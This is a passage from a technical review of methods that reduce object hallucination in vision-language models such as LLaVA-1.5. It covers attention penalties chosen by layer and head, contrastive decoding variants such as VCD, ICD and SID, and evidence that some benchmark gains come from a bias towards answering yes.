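| None | 53.0 | 76.7 | 53.0 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 77.1 | 24.6 | 75.2 |
| 5–18 | 25.0 | 76.1 | 20.4 | 76.4 |
| 19–26 | 53.4 | 77.5 | – | – |
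| 27–31 | 53.4 | 77.2 | – | – |
| 19–31 | – | – | 51.6 | 76.1 |

Both methods worked best in layers 5 to 18 and did almost nothing in the later layers. The number of layers can't explain this, since the late band in the second test has 13 layers and the middle band has 14. It is more likely that by layer 19 the model has already gathered the image information it will use. Layers 19 to 26 also have high image attention, so high attention alone doesn't show where to intervene. This fits the finding by Wang, Yang and colleagues that image attention in layers 20 to 27 does not differ between real and hallucinated objects.

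The early layers are harder to judge because changing them affected hallucination in both tests but made descriptions worse in only one. With only five early layers changed, the second method gained 28.4 points, compared with 32.6 in the middle band. But F1 fell to 75.2, so Xu and colleagues advise against using these layers. They suggest that the model has not yet formed high-level visual meanings there. In the earlier test, F1 rose slightly when the researchers changed the same layers. Neither table shows a separate search for the best strength in each band, and a boost that suits 14 middle layers may not suit five early ones.

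Xu and colleagues list exactly the same scores as the earlier paper for greedy decoding, beam search, OPERA and PAI, so they probably copied them. If their own 500 random photographs were different from the earlier paper's, the choice of photographs could easily explain the 1.4-point gap in the comparison with the unmodified model (53.0 versus 51.6).

They also tried combining the boost in the heads that deviate from the median with an explicit penalty on background patches. As the penalty grew, CHAIR-S rose from 20.4 to 31.6, 36.2 and finally 41.4. They argue that the background gives the model useful context, and that without it the model relies more on which objects usually occur together. F1 also rose, from 76.4 to 78.4, so the captions may also have named more objects, both real and hallucinated. Either way, penalizing apparently irrelevant image tokens increased hallucination even with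 the right layers.

The rule still matters when the layers are the same. *Devils in Middle Layers* restricted PAI's boost to the same layers as its own. PAI's boost and its own had similar CHAIR-S scores on LLaVA-1.5 (26.6 and 25.0), but on Shikra they scored 45.8 and 23.8.

### Layers 10 to 20 and missed objects

In *Contrast Where It Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions to look for the important layers. LLaVA-1.5 answered 1,263 adversarial POPE questions about objects that were present, 1,200 correctly and 63 incorrectly. They paired each error with a correct answer about an object of the same type and similar size. In each layer, they then divided the object's share of the image attention by its share of the image patches. For example, an object that covers 5 percent of the patches and receives 15 percent of the attention would have a value of 3.

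The value was similar for correct and incorrect answers in the early layers. It was about 1.7 times as high for correct answers in layers 10 to 20 (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2) and about 1.25 times as high in layers 21 to 31 (1.0 to 1.5). The intervals are wide because there were only 63 errors. Still, layers 10 to 20, where the difference was largest, overlap with the layers in which the two captioning methods worked best.

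All 63 errors were misses, in which the model answered no about an object that was there, so the pattern could be different when the model invents an object. Li and colleagues studied invented objects in a separate experiment. When the model wrongly answered yes, they masked the real object that attracted the most attention in the middle layers. In 136 such cases, this corrected 23.5 percent of the answers, while masking an equal area elsewhere corrected 2.2 percent.

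That comparison provides a control missing from the masking experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, and supports their conclusion that some hallucinations come from misreading a particular part of the image. In these cases, the model already attends to the image in the middle layers, but to the wrong object.

Li and colleagues use the middle layers only to locate the relevant part of the image. They then direct attention to that part in the last seven layers, because the model's attention to it fades towards the output. Steering the late layers helped captions only slightly, so this result conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that late layers barely matter. With a cap of 64 tokens, the contrastive part of their method reduced CHAIR-S from 25.2 to 21.4, and the steering reduced it only a little further, to 20.6. The steering helped more on MME, where the total score rose from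 622 to 650. Late layers may be more useful for short questions about count or position than for preventing false objects in descriptions.

### Choosing heads by their attention to text

Even within a good band of layers, a method may need to change only some of the heads. To find which parts of the model were responsible for hallucinated words, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) edited individual modules and measured how the probability of those words changed. This work, described in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, led to the AD-HH method. A workshop version, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution and Intervention*, reports that attention modules contributed more than the feed-forward networks between them, which process each position separately.

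Yang and colleagues then identified "hallucination heads", which favour text over the image. AD-HH applies its 40 percent limit on text attention only to these heads. The heads are chosen in advance, but the penalty switches on and off during generation. They report that reducing these heads' reliance on text lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on COCO captions by a factor of up to 1.7.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit from AD-HH in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*. On LLaVA-1.5 with a cap of 256 tokens, it reduced CHAIR-S from 51.8 to 35.2, a factor of about 1.5. It also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions that test general abilities, from 27.6 to 23.5. The knowledge score fell the most, from 14.5 to 8.2. The model may well need heads that rely on text to give answers that the image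 alone does not contain.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression* (Sarkar, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPIN, which instead suppresses the heads that attend least to the image at each step. Xu and colleagues describe this as a binary mask, meaning that SPIN either keeps a head's output or removes it entirely. A head that attends to the image while the model writes "dog" and to the preceding text while it writes "with" can therefore be active for the first word and suppressed for the second.

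Silencing a head is more drastic than lowering its text weights. If a head gives 90 percent of its attention to text and 10 percent to the image, setting its text weights to zero and renormalising would make it pass on only image information. SPIN would remove the image information as well. Some of the lost text information may be harmless or necessary. For example, a head that attends to the previous token might help the model complete "suitcase" after "suit", and its low image attention would not make it a cause of hallucination.

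*Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) tested a rule of this kind on LLaVA. The researchers ranked the heads within each layer by their total attention to the image. Silencing the low-ranking heads significantly reduced hallucination, while silencing the high-ranking ones roughly doubled it. So a head's attention to the image helps identify its role. But silencing the low-ranking heads also shortened the descriptions and lowered F1, and shorter descriptions tend to have better CHAIR scores anyway. The researchers attribute the loss to silencing heads in every layer, which suggests that a method should choose layers and heads together.

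*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, by Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), combines the two choices in a method called VisFlow. VisFlow suppresses text attention only in layers 0 to 7, but attention to the system prompt in any layer. It classifies the heads once, while the model processes the image and the request, and keeps that classification for the whole answer. This saves computation compared with reclassifying them at every step, but it assumes that a head's role stays the same as the caption grows.

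### Choosing heads by removing them

Sun and colleagues selected heads by their effect on the output. They removed one head at a time from the model and recorded how much the probability of each word in a caption fell. A head's score is the average fall for hallucinated words minus the average fall for other words, divided by a measure of how much the falls vary:

E = (mean fall, hallucinated − mean fall, other) / √(variance, hallucinated + variance, other)

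Suppose that removing one head lowers the probability of hallucinated words by 0.06 on average and that of other words by 0.01. If the standard deviations are 0.08 and 0.06, the head's score E is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If removing a second head lowers the probability of both kinds of word by 0.06, its score is zero. The second head contributes as much to hallucinated words as the first, but it contributes equally to correct ones, so the method does not penalize it.

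Their method, Attention Imbalance Rectification, changes the 20 heads with the highest scores, about 2 percent of those in LLaVA-1.5. Most are in the middle and upper layers, especially the middle. In these heads, text receives on average 5.1 times as much total attention as the image, compared with 2.4 times across all heads and 1.5 times in the 20 lowest-scoring heads. The top heads also resemble those of Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's base language model, more closely than the lowest-scoring heads do. Sun and colleagues suggest that the top heads may have kept behavior from before the model learned to use images.

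When a selected head's attention to text exceeds a threshold of 0.3, the method multiplies the head's text weights by 0.1 and its image weights by 3.5. A head with 5.1 times as much attention to text as to the image would then have nearly seven times as much attention to the image as to text. Taken literally, the printed formula would make the method change all 20 heads almost all the time, because it sums the attention to text over all text tokens. If 50 text tokens each gave 20 percent of their attention to text, the sum would be 10, far above the threshold.

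The full method reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 51.8 to 28.8 and raised its MM-Vet score from 27.6 to 32.0. Changing the balance between text and image in the 20 heads alone reduced CHAIR-S to 32.1, while the second component, which evens out the attention weights, alone reduced it only to 48.6. The full method also beat AD-HH on Shikra (30.3 against 36.9), InstructBLIP (30.1 against 36.0) and MiniGPT-4 (21.3 against 32.8).

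The comparison with AD-HH does not isolate the effect of head selection, because the two methods also change the heads differently. Applying the same change to 20 random heads would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking. Jiang, Wu and colleagues ran a control of this kind in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026). They studied questions with the false premise that an object is in the image. To find the heads responsible for hallucination, they replaced each head's output with its output for a neutral question about the same image and measured whether the model's preference for the false answer fell.

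In all five models tested, removing the heads that drove the false answer reduced hallucination. Removing the same number of random heads left the rate near its original level, and removing heads that opposed the false answer raised it. This is strong evidence that the choice of heads matters, at least for misleading questions. A method that suppresses heads based on a general attention pattern may therefore also suppress some that reduce hallucination.

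Attention measurements and head removal can also be used together. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, first listed heads whose attention to the image drops around hallucinated words, then used removal to narrow the list to 32. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* divides each head's output into the part that comes from the image and the part that comes from text. It finds that the text part can determine the next word even when the image receives attention, so a useful head can still contribute to an error.

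### How far the choices transfer

The middle band seems to vary with a model's design. *Devils in Middle Layers* used layers 3 to 13 for Shikra and 3 to 14 for MiniGPT-4. For the larger LLaVA-1.5, which has 40 layers, Xu and colleagues recommend about layers 8 to 24. *Devils in Middle Layers* used layers 5 to 18 for that model and still reduced CHAIR-S from 49.8 to 25.8. The boundaries evidently don't have to be exact, but these are all older models with similar language decoders.

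Fu (2026), in *Self-Correction Inside the Model*, studied a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Her method, ICLA, trains a small module that lets each layer retrieve information from earlier layers at the same position in the text. On POPE questions that the original model answered wrongly and ICLA corrected, the module retrieved mostly from layers 19 to 21 and 24 to 25 of the model's 28, and almost nothing from the layers around them. The pattern was different in LLaVA-1.5, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The main text reports no consistent concentration in particular layers, while the appendix reports frequent retrieval from intermediate layers.

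This is a reason not to copy layer numbers from one model to another, but it doesn't show that the best band for an attention penalty has moved. The module can retrieve only from layer 16 onwards. Scaled to 28 layers, LLaVA-1.5's band of 5 to 18 would be roughly 4 to 16, almost none of which the module can reach. Also, a layer may hold useful information for a later correction and still be a poor place to change attention.

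Fu's tests of existing methods are more direct evidence of a transfer problem. DoLa, which subtracts an earlier layer's predictions from those of the last layer, left LLaVA-1.5's MME perception score almost unchanged (1,485 against 1,484) but reduced Qwen2.5-VL's from 1,689 to 1,403. DeCo and DAMO, which also combine information across layers, each reduced Qwen2.5-VL's score only slightly, to 1,681. None of the three methods penalises attention, but all depend on assumptions about what different layers do.

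Jiang and colleagues report more encouraging results. They found driving and resisting heads in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 as well as in two LLaVA models, mostly in the middle to deep layers. Their procedure for finding these heads worked across models, but each model needed its own list. Removing the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate by 20.2 points in LLaVA but only 6.3 points in Qwen2.5-VL.

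Someone adapting one of these methods to a new model would therefore have to test the layers again. Plotting image attention by layer can suggest candidate bands, but the late layers of LLaVA-1.5 show why this isn't enough. They would also need to change one band at a time on a set of captioned images, try several strengths in each, and record object recall along with CHAIR. In some models, such as Gemma-4, short-range layers may no longer reach the image late in a long caption, so boosting image attention there would have no effect.

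The heads need a separate ranking, preferably based on the effect of removing each one, and a control that changes the same number of random heads. Jiang and colleagues used 256 examples to find their heads. Removing each of 1,024 heads in turn on 256 captions would take about 262,000 passes through the model, but only once per model. The route-gating method estimates these effects from a single pass and its gradient, which would save much of that computation if the estimates are accurate. The images used to choose layers, heads and strengths should differ from those used in the final test, because with this many options some will look good by chance.

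## Contrastive decoding: subtracting what the model says without a clear view

An attention penalty acts on particular tokens, heads or layers, so someone has to find the right ones for each model. Contrastive decoding usually leaves the model's internals unchanged. It runs the model a second time under worse conditions, called the reference pass, and lowers the scores of words that score highly in that pass. Researchers first used the idea with text-only language models, contrasting a large model's predictions with those of a smaller, weaker one. A single vision-language model can provide both sets of predictions, because degrading its view of the image makes it weaker.

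### How Visual Contrastive Decoding picks a word

Leng and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Visual Contrastive Decoding, or VCD. It works as follows:

1. Add random noise to a copy of the image in many small steps, as in the training of diffusion models, which generate images.
2. Give the model the original image, the request and the text so far, and record the logits for the next token.
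3. Do the same with the noisy copy.
4. Combine the two logits of each token into (1 + α) · logit(clean) − α · logit(noisy). The contrast weight α is 1 by default.
5. Remove every token whose probability with the clean image is less than a fraction β of the top token's. The default for β is 0.1.
6. Apply the softmax to the remaining combined logits and sample the next token.

The weights 1 + α and −α add up to 1, so a token with the same logit in both passes keeps that logit. A token gains if noise lowers its logit and loses if noise raises it.

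Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen counter with a kettle but no microwave, and the model has written "On the counter there is a". The logits in this table are invented.

| Next word | Clean logit | Normal probability | Noisy logit | Combined logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "microwave" | 10.0 | 60% | 9.5 | 10.5 | 15% |
| "kettle" | 9.6 | 40% | 7.0 | 12.2 | 85% |
| "anvil" | 3.0 | 0.05% | −7.0 | 13.0 | Removed |

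With the clean image, the logit for "microwave" is 0.4 higher than the logit for "kettle". Noise hides the kettle, so the logit for "kettle" falls by 2.6. The logit for "microwave" falls by only 0.5, because a microwave is still a good guess for a kitchen. "Microwave" therefore leads by 2.5 in the noisy pass, and the subtraction puts "kettle" ahead. *Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the leading word loses its place when its lead in the noisy pass is more than (1 + α)/α times its lead in the clean pass, or more than twice that lead when α is 1. Here the noisy lead is about six times the clean one. The condition is the same whether or not the leading word is correct.

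The method needs its fifth step, the plausibility constraint, to exclude words like "anvil". Noise lowers this word's logit so much that it ends up with the highest combined value, but the constraint removes it because its probability with the clean image is far below a tenth of that of "microwave". With β at 0.1, a token survives only if its clean logit is within 2.3 of the highest. If the top token has a probability above 91 percent, no other token can survive, so VCD can't correct a hallucinated token with a probability that high.

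The constraint seems to matter more than the contrast weight. When Leng and colleagues varied the contrast weight, α, from 0.25 to 1, LLaVA-1.5 scored between 578 and 592 on MME's four sets of hallucination questions. Raising β, which controls the constraint, from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score from 592 to 635.

Leng and colleagues probably did not add noise the way their paper describes. In the paper, each step multiplies the image by √(1 − γ) and adds Gaussian noise with variance γ. With γ at the specified 0.1, 100 steps would leave about half a percent of the original signal. VCD uses 500 steps for MME and 999 for POPE, so the image would be pure noise in both cases. But they report that the MME results are sensitive to the number of steps within this range, so their software probably adds the noise more gradually.

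### The gain on POPE

VCD's headline result is a gain of up to 7.4 points in F1 on POPE over direct sampling. The largest gain was for Qwen-VL on the popular split of GQA photographs, where F1 rose from 74.8 to 82.2. On the random COCO split, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 by 5.8 points over direct sampling but by only 2.5 over greedy decoding, so part of the headline gain may come from the choice of baseline.

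For LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, most of the improvement came from higher recall, not from rejecting more absent objects. InstructBLIP improved mainly in precision.

### Does noise bring out the right mistakes?

VCD assumes that adding noise to an image makes a model rely more on which words usually fit the text and which objects often appeared together in its training data. Leng and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. As they added noise, "black" became less probable, and usual banana colours such as yellow and green became more probable. They also found that noise made models hallucinate more often both common COCO objects and three objects that often appear with a dining table.

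Jo, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, measured the effect of noise on whole captions. As they added noise to the images, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I rose from 12.1 to 33.1 and its F1 fell from 77.6 to 30.5. Noise clearly causes hallucinations, but that doesn't guarantee that the subtraction will help. It helps only if noise lowers the true word's score more than the false word's at the moment when the model chooses between them.

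VCD may fail when part of the image prompted the mistake, as in the earlier example where LLaVA-1.5 identified folds in clothing as a handbag. Suppose "handbag" has a clean logit of 9 and "coat" has 8.8. If noise hides the folds, the logit for "handbag" might drop to 6 while "coat" drops only to 7.5. The combined logits are then 12 and 10.1, so VCD has made the false word more likely. The masking experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues suggests that hallucinations of this kind are common.

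The reference pass can also be too accurate to help. In *Self-Introspective Decoding*, Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that models given a noisy image or a misleading instruction still did fairly well on yes-or-no questions. They infer that the correct answer usually remained the most probable one. Subtracting the reference pass would then do little to strengthen that answer and might add random noise to the other logits.

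### Other reference passes

Later methods keep the subtraction but change where the reference predictions come from.

| Method | Source of the reference predictions | Separate run? |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | The image with added noise | Yes |
| ICD | The original image with a misleading instruction | Yes |
| SID | The least-attended image tokens after an early layer | Partly |
| M3ID | The request and the text so far, without an image | Yes |
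| DoLa | An earlier layer of the normal run | No |

Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) puts a sentence such as "You are a confused object detector" before the request. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, designed it mainly for models whose Q-Former reads the instruction. In InstructBLIP, the instruction influences what the query vectors extract from the image, so a confusing one can disturb the visual information before it reaches the language model. Prefixes meant to increase the model's confidence also increased hallucinations, though less than the negative ones did, so some of the effect may come from adding any unfamiliar sentence.

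The printed formula for ICD subtracts λ times the disturbed logits from the normal ones but does not multiply the normal logits by 1 + λ. If the prefix had no effect and λ were 1, every logit would cancel to zero and all the tokens that pass the plausibility constraint would become equally likely, whereas VCD's formula would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. Huo and colleagues treat ICD as using VCD's formula, which avoids the problem. On the random COCO split of POPE, InstructBLIP's F1 was 80.4 by default, 83.7 with VCD and 85.6 with ICD. The default results match Leng and colleagues' figures for direct sampling, so the same caution about the baseline applies.

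ICD has another problem with descriptions. Huo and colleagues found that models often refuse to answer when given the misleading instruction. The reference pass then contains the wording of a refusal, and subtracting it can't single out a false object.

Self-Introspective Decoding, or SID, is designed to produce mistakes that better fit the scene. In LLaVA-1.5, the reference pass receives the whole image for the first three layers. SID then ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive from the latest token, averaged over the heads, and keeps the lowest tenth, about 58 of the 576. It repeats the selection for every new token. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the remaining patches show mostly background. The early layers have already passed some visual information to the text, so the model can still guess at objects that suit the scene.

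Huo and colleagues found that discarding all the image tokens after the first layer was not optimal, which they attribute to "aimless" hallucinations unrelated to the picture. Discarding tokens only in late layers made little difference to normal decoding, because the model had already used the image. With the chosen settings and greedy decoding, SID reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 49.6 to 44.2, compared with 46.8 for VCD.

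SID also depended less on the plausibility constraint. On the random COCO split, LLaVA-1.5 had an accuracy of 84.9 percent with ordinary sampling. VCD raised this to 87.7 percent with the constraint but lowered it to 83.3 percent without it. SID raised it to 88.8 percent with the constraint and 87.2 percent without it. This suggests that SID's subtraction does less damage to words that should remain likely.

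Huo and colleagues also tried adding predictions instead of subtracting them, using a run that kept only the most attended image tokens. With greedy decoding, this worked nearly as well as SID on the random split (89.1 against 89.3 percent) but not on the adversarial split (80.1 against 83.3 percent). Subtracting a reference pass that produces scene-related errors has an advantage on adversarial questions because it can directly lower the false answer's score.

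M3ID, short for Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding, removes the image altogether. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, based it on a comparison of the model's predictions with and without the image. They measured the Hellinger distance between the two, which is zero when the predictions are identical:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) √Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

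Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of token i in the two predictions. As LLaVA's captions grew longer, the distance shrank and the number of hallucinated objects rose. Favero and colleagues conclude that the model gradually forgets the image, but they acknowledge that the distance may also shrink because the text alone can lead to the same next word once the caption contains most of what matters in the picture. For example, a model that has written "peanut bu" can finish "butter" without the image.

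To counteract the fading, M3ID increases the contrast weight with each token. The combined log-probability is

log p(with image) + (e^(λt) − 1) · [log p(with image) − log p(without image)]

where t is the position in the generated text and λ sets the rate of growth. If λ were 0.02, the weight would be 0.22 at token 10, 1.0 at token 35 and 6.4 at token 100. The first words would be almost unaffected, while late words would depend mainly on how much the image raised their probability. *CRoPS* (2026) contrasts this schedule with SID's, whose weight stays constant.

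M3ID switches the correction off when the top token's probability exceeds a threshold. This protects obvious words such as "butter", which the model predicts confidently with or without the image. Unlike the plausibility constraint, this threshold turns the correction on or off for a whole step. When the correction is on, the printed formula does not exclude unlikely tokens, so a word like "anvil" could still be chosen. Favero and colleagues report that M3ID reduced the percentage of hallucinated objects in captions by 25 percent for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

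PAI's text-only subtraction is the same kind of contrast but much weaker. Its default weights correspond to an α of 0.1 in VCD's formula.

*DoLa* (2023) proposed its contrast between layers, which needs no degraded image, to make text-only language models more factually accurate. In a vision-language model, the earlier layer may lack some visual information, since LLaVA-1.5 seems to interpret much of the image in layers 19 to 26. But that layer may also lack grammar or general knowledge, and the subtraction cannot separate those gaps from the missing visual information. In Huo and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, DoLa reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S only from 49.6 to 47.1.

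No reference pass has proved best for every model and benchmark. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compared noise and a missing image with two other degraded inputs: the same image shrunk to a thirty-second of its width and height and then enlarged again, and an image edited by a model that tried to insert the object named in the question. Of these inputs, the edited image helped InstructBLIP most on POPE and MME, but it improved LLaVA-1.5 only slightly on POPE.

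The edited image is the most targeted of these references. If someone asks about a dog and there isn't one, the editor adds a dog, the model answers yes for the edited image, and the subtraction pushes its final answer towards no. But if the image already contains a small dog, the editor might make it much more obvious. If "yes" led "no" by 1 with the original image and by 3 with the edited one, the subtraction would give 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, changing the model's correct "yes" to "no".

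Lee and colleagues found that references with higher entropy, meaning more evenly spread predictions, generally worked better. The edited images are an exception because their entropy on POPE was very low, so entropy alone is not enough to identify a good reference. Their method combines several kinds of altered image and uses entropy to set the influence of each.

### Steering attention in both passes

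Subtracting logits uses only the model's outputs, but a degraded input also changes the model's internal computation. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCD* that the gains from VCD and ICD coincide with shifts in attention between image and text. In an earlier version of the work, Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO images. Noise reduced attention to the image tokens and slightly increased attention to text, and more noise had a stronger effect. Misleading instructions shifted attention in the same direction, and combining them with noise produced a larger shift.

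This doesn't establish that the shift causes the gains. VCD subtracts the logits after the last layer, too late to change the attention used to compute the current word. The shift is more likely to occur in the reference pass, where the noisy image contains less to attend to. The shift may also be small. Jo and colleagues found that noise lowered the average share of attention on the image only from 9.82 to 9.56 percent at its lowest point, although the hallucination rate rose sharply in the same experiment. The amount of attention alone seems unlikely to explain why a noisy pass makes so many more mistakes.

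Attention-Steerable Contrastive Decoding (ASCD) produces both sets of predictions by changing attention directly. It first runs the model on a set of sample images and selects the heads that most consistently favour text. In one pass, it strengthens those heads' attention to the image, using PAI's rule of adding α|A| to a score A. In the other, it weakens attention to the few most-attended image tokens. It then uses VCD's formula to subtract the second pass's predictions from the first's.

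For example, when Wang, Bi and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 about an orange tinted blue, the weakened pass favoured "orange" and the strengthened pass favoured "blue". Subtracting the weakened pass from the strengthened one widened the gap between the two answers. The method therefore intervenes on attention, like those in the previous two sections, and then contrasts the results.

With greedy decoding, ASCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 53.2 to 35.6. In the same test, VCD raised it to 56.8 and ICD lowered it only to 52.8. The comparison doesn't include recall or F1 for the captions, so ASCD may have improved its score partly by mentioning fewer objects. Weakening the most attended image tokens worked better than weakening the same number of random ones. The most attended tokens can't all have been empty attention sinks, or weakening them would have had little effect.

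### Subtracting attention weights

Attention Contrastive Decoding, which Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, subtracts attention weights instead of logits. In VCD, the noisy pass can still produce grammatical sentences, so it gives high probabilities to words such as "the" and "of". Chen and colleagues argue that subtracting its logits wrongly penalises these words.

Their explanation gives the result as the original probability divided by a power of the noisy one, but VCD's formula also raises the original probability to the power 1 + α. A function word with the same logit in both passes therefore keeps that logit. Another word can still overtake it if that word's logit is lower with the noisy image, because VCD then raises that word's logit. VCD may therefore damage a sentence without lowering the logits of its function words.

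The new method calculates attention for the clean and noisy images at every layer and head. If A is a token's weight with the clean image and A′ is its weight with the noisy one, the rule is

- (1 + α)A if A is greater than A′
- (1 + α)A − αA′ otherwise

The idea is that noise takes attention away from useful places and sends it to misleading ones. Suppose α is 1 and a head attends to three things:

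| Target | Clean weight | Noisy weight | Plain subtraction | Chen and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with the kettle | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Background patch | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Text | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The background patch and the text lose weight, as they would under an attention penalty. But the targets come from comparing two passes, so the method doesn't need a list of sinks or a limit on text attention. Plain subtraction already raises any weight that is higher with the clean image, here the kettle patch's from 0.20 to 0.30. Chen and colleagues introduced the special rule for that patch because they thought plain subtraction would penalise useful regions. The rule raises the patch's weight further, and the weights then add up to 1.10, so this head passes on more information than usual.

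The evidence that VCD harms wording is more convincing than this part of the explanation. On LLaVA-1.5's captions, VCD lowered BLEU-4, which measures how many short phrases match human captions, from 0.094 to 0.054. Attention Contrastive Decoding, using the same noisy images, scored 0.096. Correct but unusual wording can also lower a BLEU score, but Chen and colleagues found outright failures too. On MME, 69.2 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers with VCD were malformed, some of them endless loops of non-English tokens, while Attention Contrastive Decoding produced no malformed answers.

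They say the loops occur because the subtraction pushes the end marker below the plausibility threshold. But in their formula the threshold depends only on the clean pass, so the subtraction can't remove the marker this way. It could still rank the marker below the other tokens that pass the threshold, which would also keep the answer from ending.

Contrastive decoding reduced hallucination modestly. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S was 54.1 with ordinary sampling, 51.8 with VCD and 51.0 with Attention Contrastive Decoding. Recall rose from 73.4 percent to 76.8 and 78.3 percent respectively, so the lower hallucination rate did not come from leaving out real objects.

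Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer attention. Two sets of attention weights can differ by only a limited amount, whereas the bound on the difference between two sets of logits grows with the size of the model. These bounds are hard to compare because the change in attention must still pass through the remaining layers, which could amplify it. They acknowledge that they can't rule this out and rely on measurements of the output instead.

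### A contrast within one pass

Attention-space Contrastive Guidance, by Jo and colleagues, doesn't need a second run of the model. At each layer, it calculates the attention output for the current token twice, once normally and once with the image tokens masked. The masked output approximates what the model would do without the image. The method subtracts the masked output from the normal one, multiplies the difference by γ, and adds the result to the normal output. For LLaVA-1.5, γ is 2.4.

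This contrast has a simple relation to an attention penalty. In a single head, let s be the image's share of attention, I the weighted average of the image tokens' values, and T the same average for all other tokens. The normal output is sI + (1 − s)T. Masking the image leaves T, so the difference is s(I − T). Adding γ times the difference gives

(1 + γ)sI + [1 − (1 + γ)s]T

The image's share has grown from s to (1 + γ)s, and every other token has lost the same fraction of its weight. With γ at 2.4, an image share of 10 percent becomes 34 percent. A uniform penalty on all non-image tokens could produce the same output, unless the original share exceeds about 29 percent. The weights on the other tokens then become negative, which no ordinary penalty can produce.

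Jo and colleagues add a correction because the masked output T still contains visual information, which earlier layers mixed into the text tokens. The correction removes the component of the difference parallel to T. For a single head, this removes the subtracted text term entirely and leaves γs times the component of I perpendicular to T. The corrected method therefore adds visual information that the text doesn't already supply.

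With captions capped at 128 tokens, the method reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 56.2 to 21.0 and raised F1 from 70.6 to 74.4. VCD reduced CHAIR-S only to 55.0. Without the correction, the method had a CHAIR-S of 30.4 at about the same F1, so the correction accounts for part of the improvement.

Even the uncorrected result differs from that of Liu, Zheng and Chen, whose uniform boost increased hallucination. They tested only one boost strength and allowed longer captions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

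Jo and colleagues apply the method in every layer, and also tested it in groups of eight layers. The first eight gave the best balance, with a CHAIR-I of 7.1 and an F1 of 77.5 at a γ of 2.5. Layers 9 to 16 needed a γ of 6 to reach a CHAIR-I of 11.1, with an F1 of 74.8. In the tests that changed attention, layers 5 to 18 worked best, which is another reason to choose the layers separately for each method.

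The guidance makes LLaVA-1.5 more cautious as well as more accurate. Above a γ of about 2.4, F1 fell sharply and the captions became very short. On POPE's adversarial split, precision rose from 74.4 to 85.6 percent, but recall fell from 88.9 to 79.9. On the random split, where false objects are easier to reject, the lost recall outweighed the gain in precision, and F1 fell from 89.3 to 87.2.

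## Whether contrastive decoding's gains come from the contrast

Contrastive decoding can raise a benchmark score without reducing hallucination. The subtraction may make a model more likely to answer yes, and the plausibility constraint makes sampling less random. Yin and colleagues argue that these two effects explain the gains of VCD, ICD and SID on POPE, and that the methods do not address hallucination.

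### A push towards yes

Greedy decoding is the cleanest setting for testing the subtraction, because the most probable token always passes the constraint, so the constraint can't help by itself. Yin and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding on two sets of POPE questions. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracy and the share of yes answers, since half the questions are about objects that are present.

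| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | Yes answers | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| COCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 84.9% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 91.3% | 35.3% |

On the COCO questions, VCD gained 1.5 points of accuracy even though it affirmed absent objects nearly four times as often. Accuracy rose because the unmodified model missed many present objects and rarely affirmed absent ones. On the GQA questions, the model already answered yes too often, and VCD made it do so even more. If hallucinating means affirming an object that isn't there, VCD increased it on both sets. Averaged over the three COCO splits, VCD's accuracy was 85.6 percent, against 85.5 for greedy decoding.

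When the model answered the random COCO questions from VCD's noisy image alone, it answered yes 28.2 percent of the time and was 76.7 percent accurate. These figures imply that it missed nearly half of the present objects and affirmed 1.5 percent of the absent ones, fewer than with the clean image, although the noise is supposed to bring out hallucinations. Because the noisy pass leans towards no, subtracting it pushes the final answer towards yes.

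Yin and colleagues report the same tendency toward no in SID's reference pass, with 23.6 percent yes answers and 79.0 percent accuracy. Those two figures can't both be right, because on a balanced set, a yes rate of 23.6 percent limits accuracy to at most 73.6 percent.

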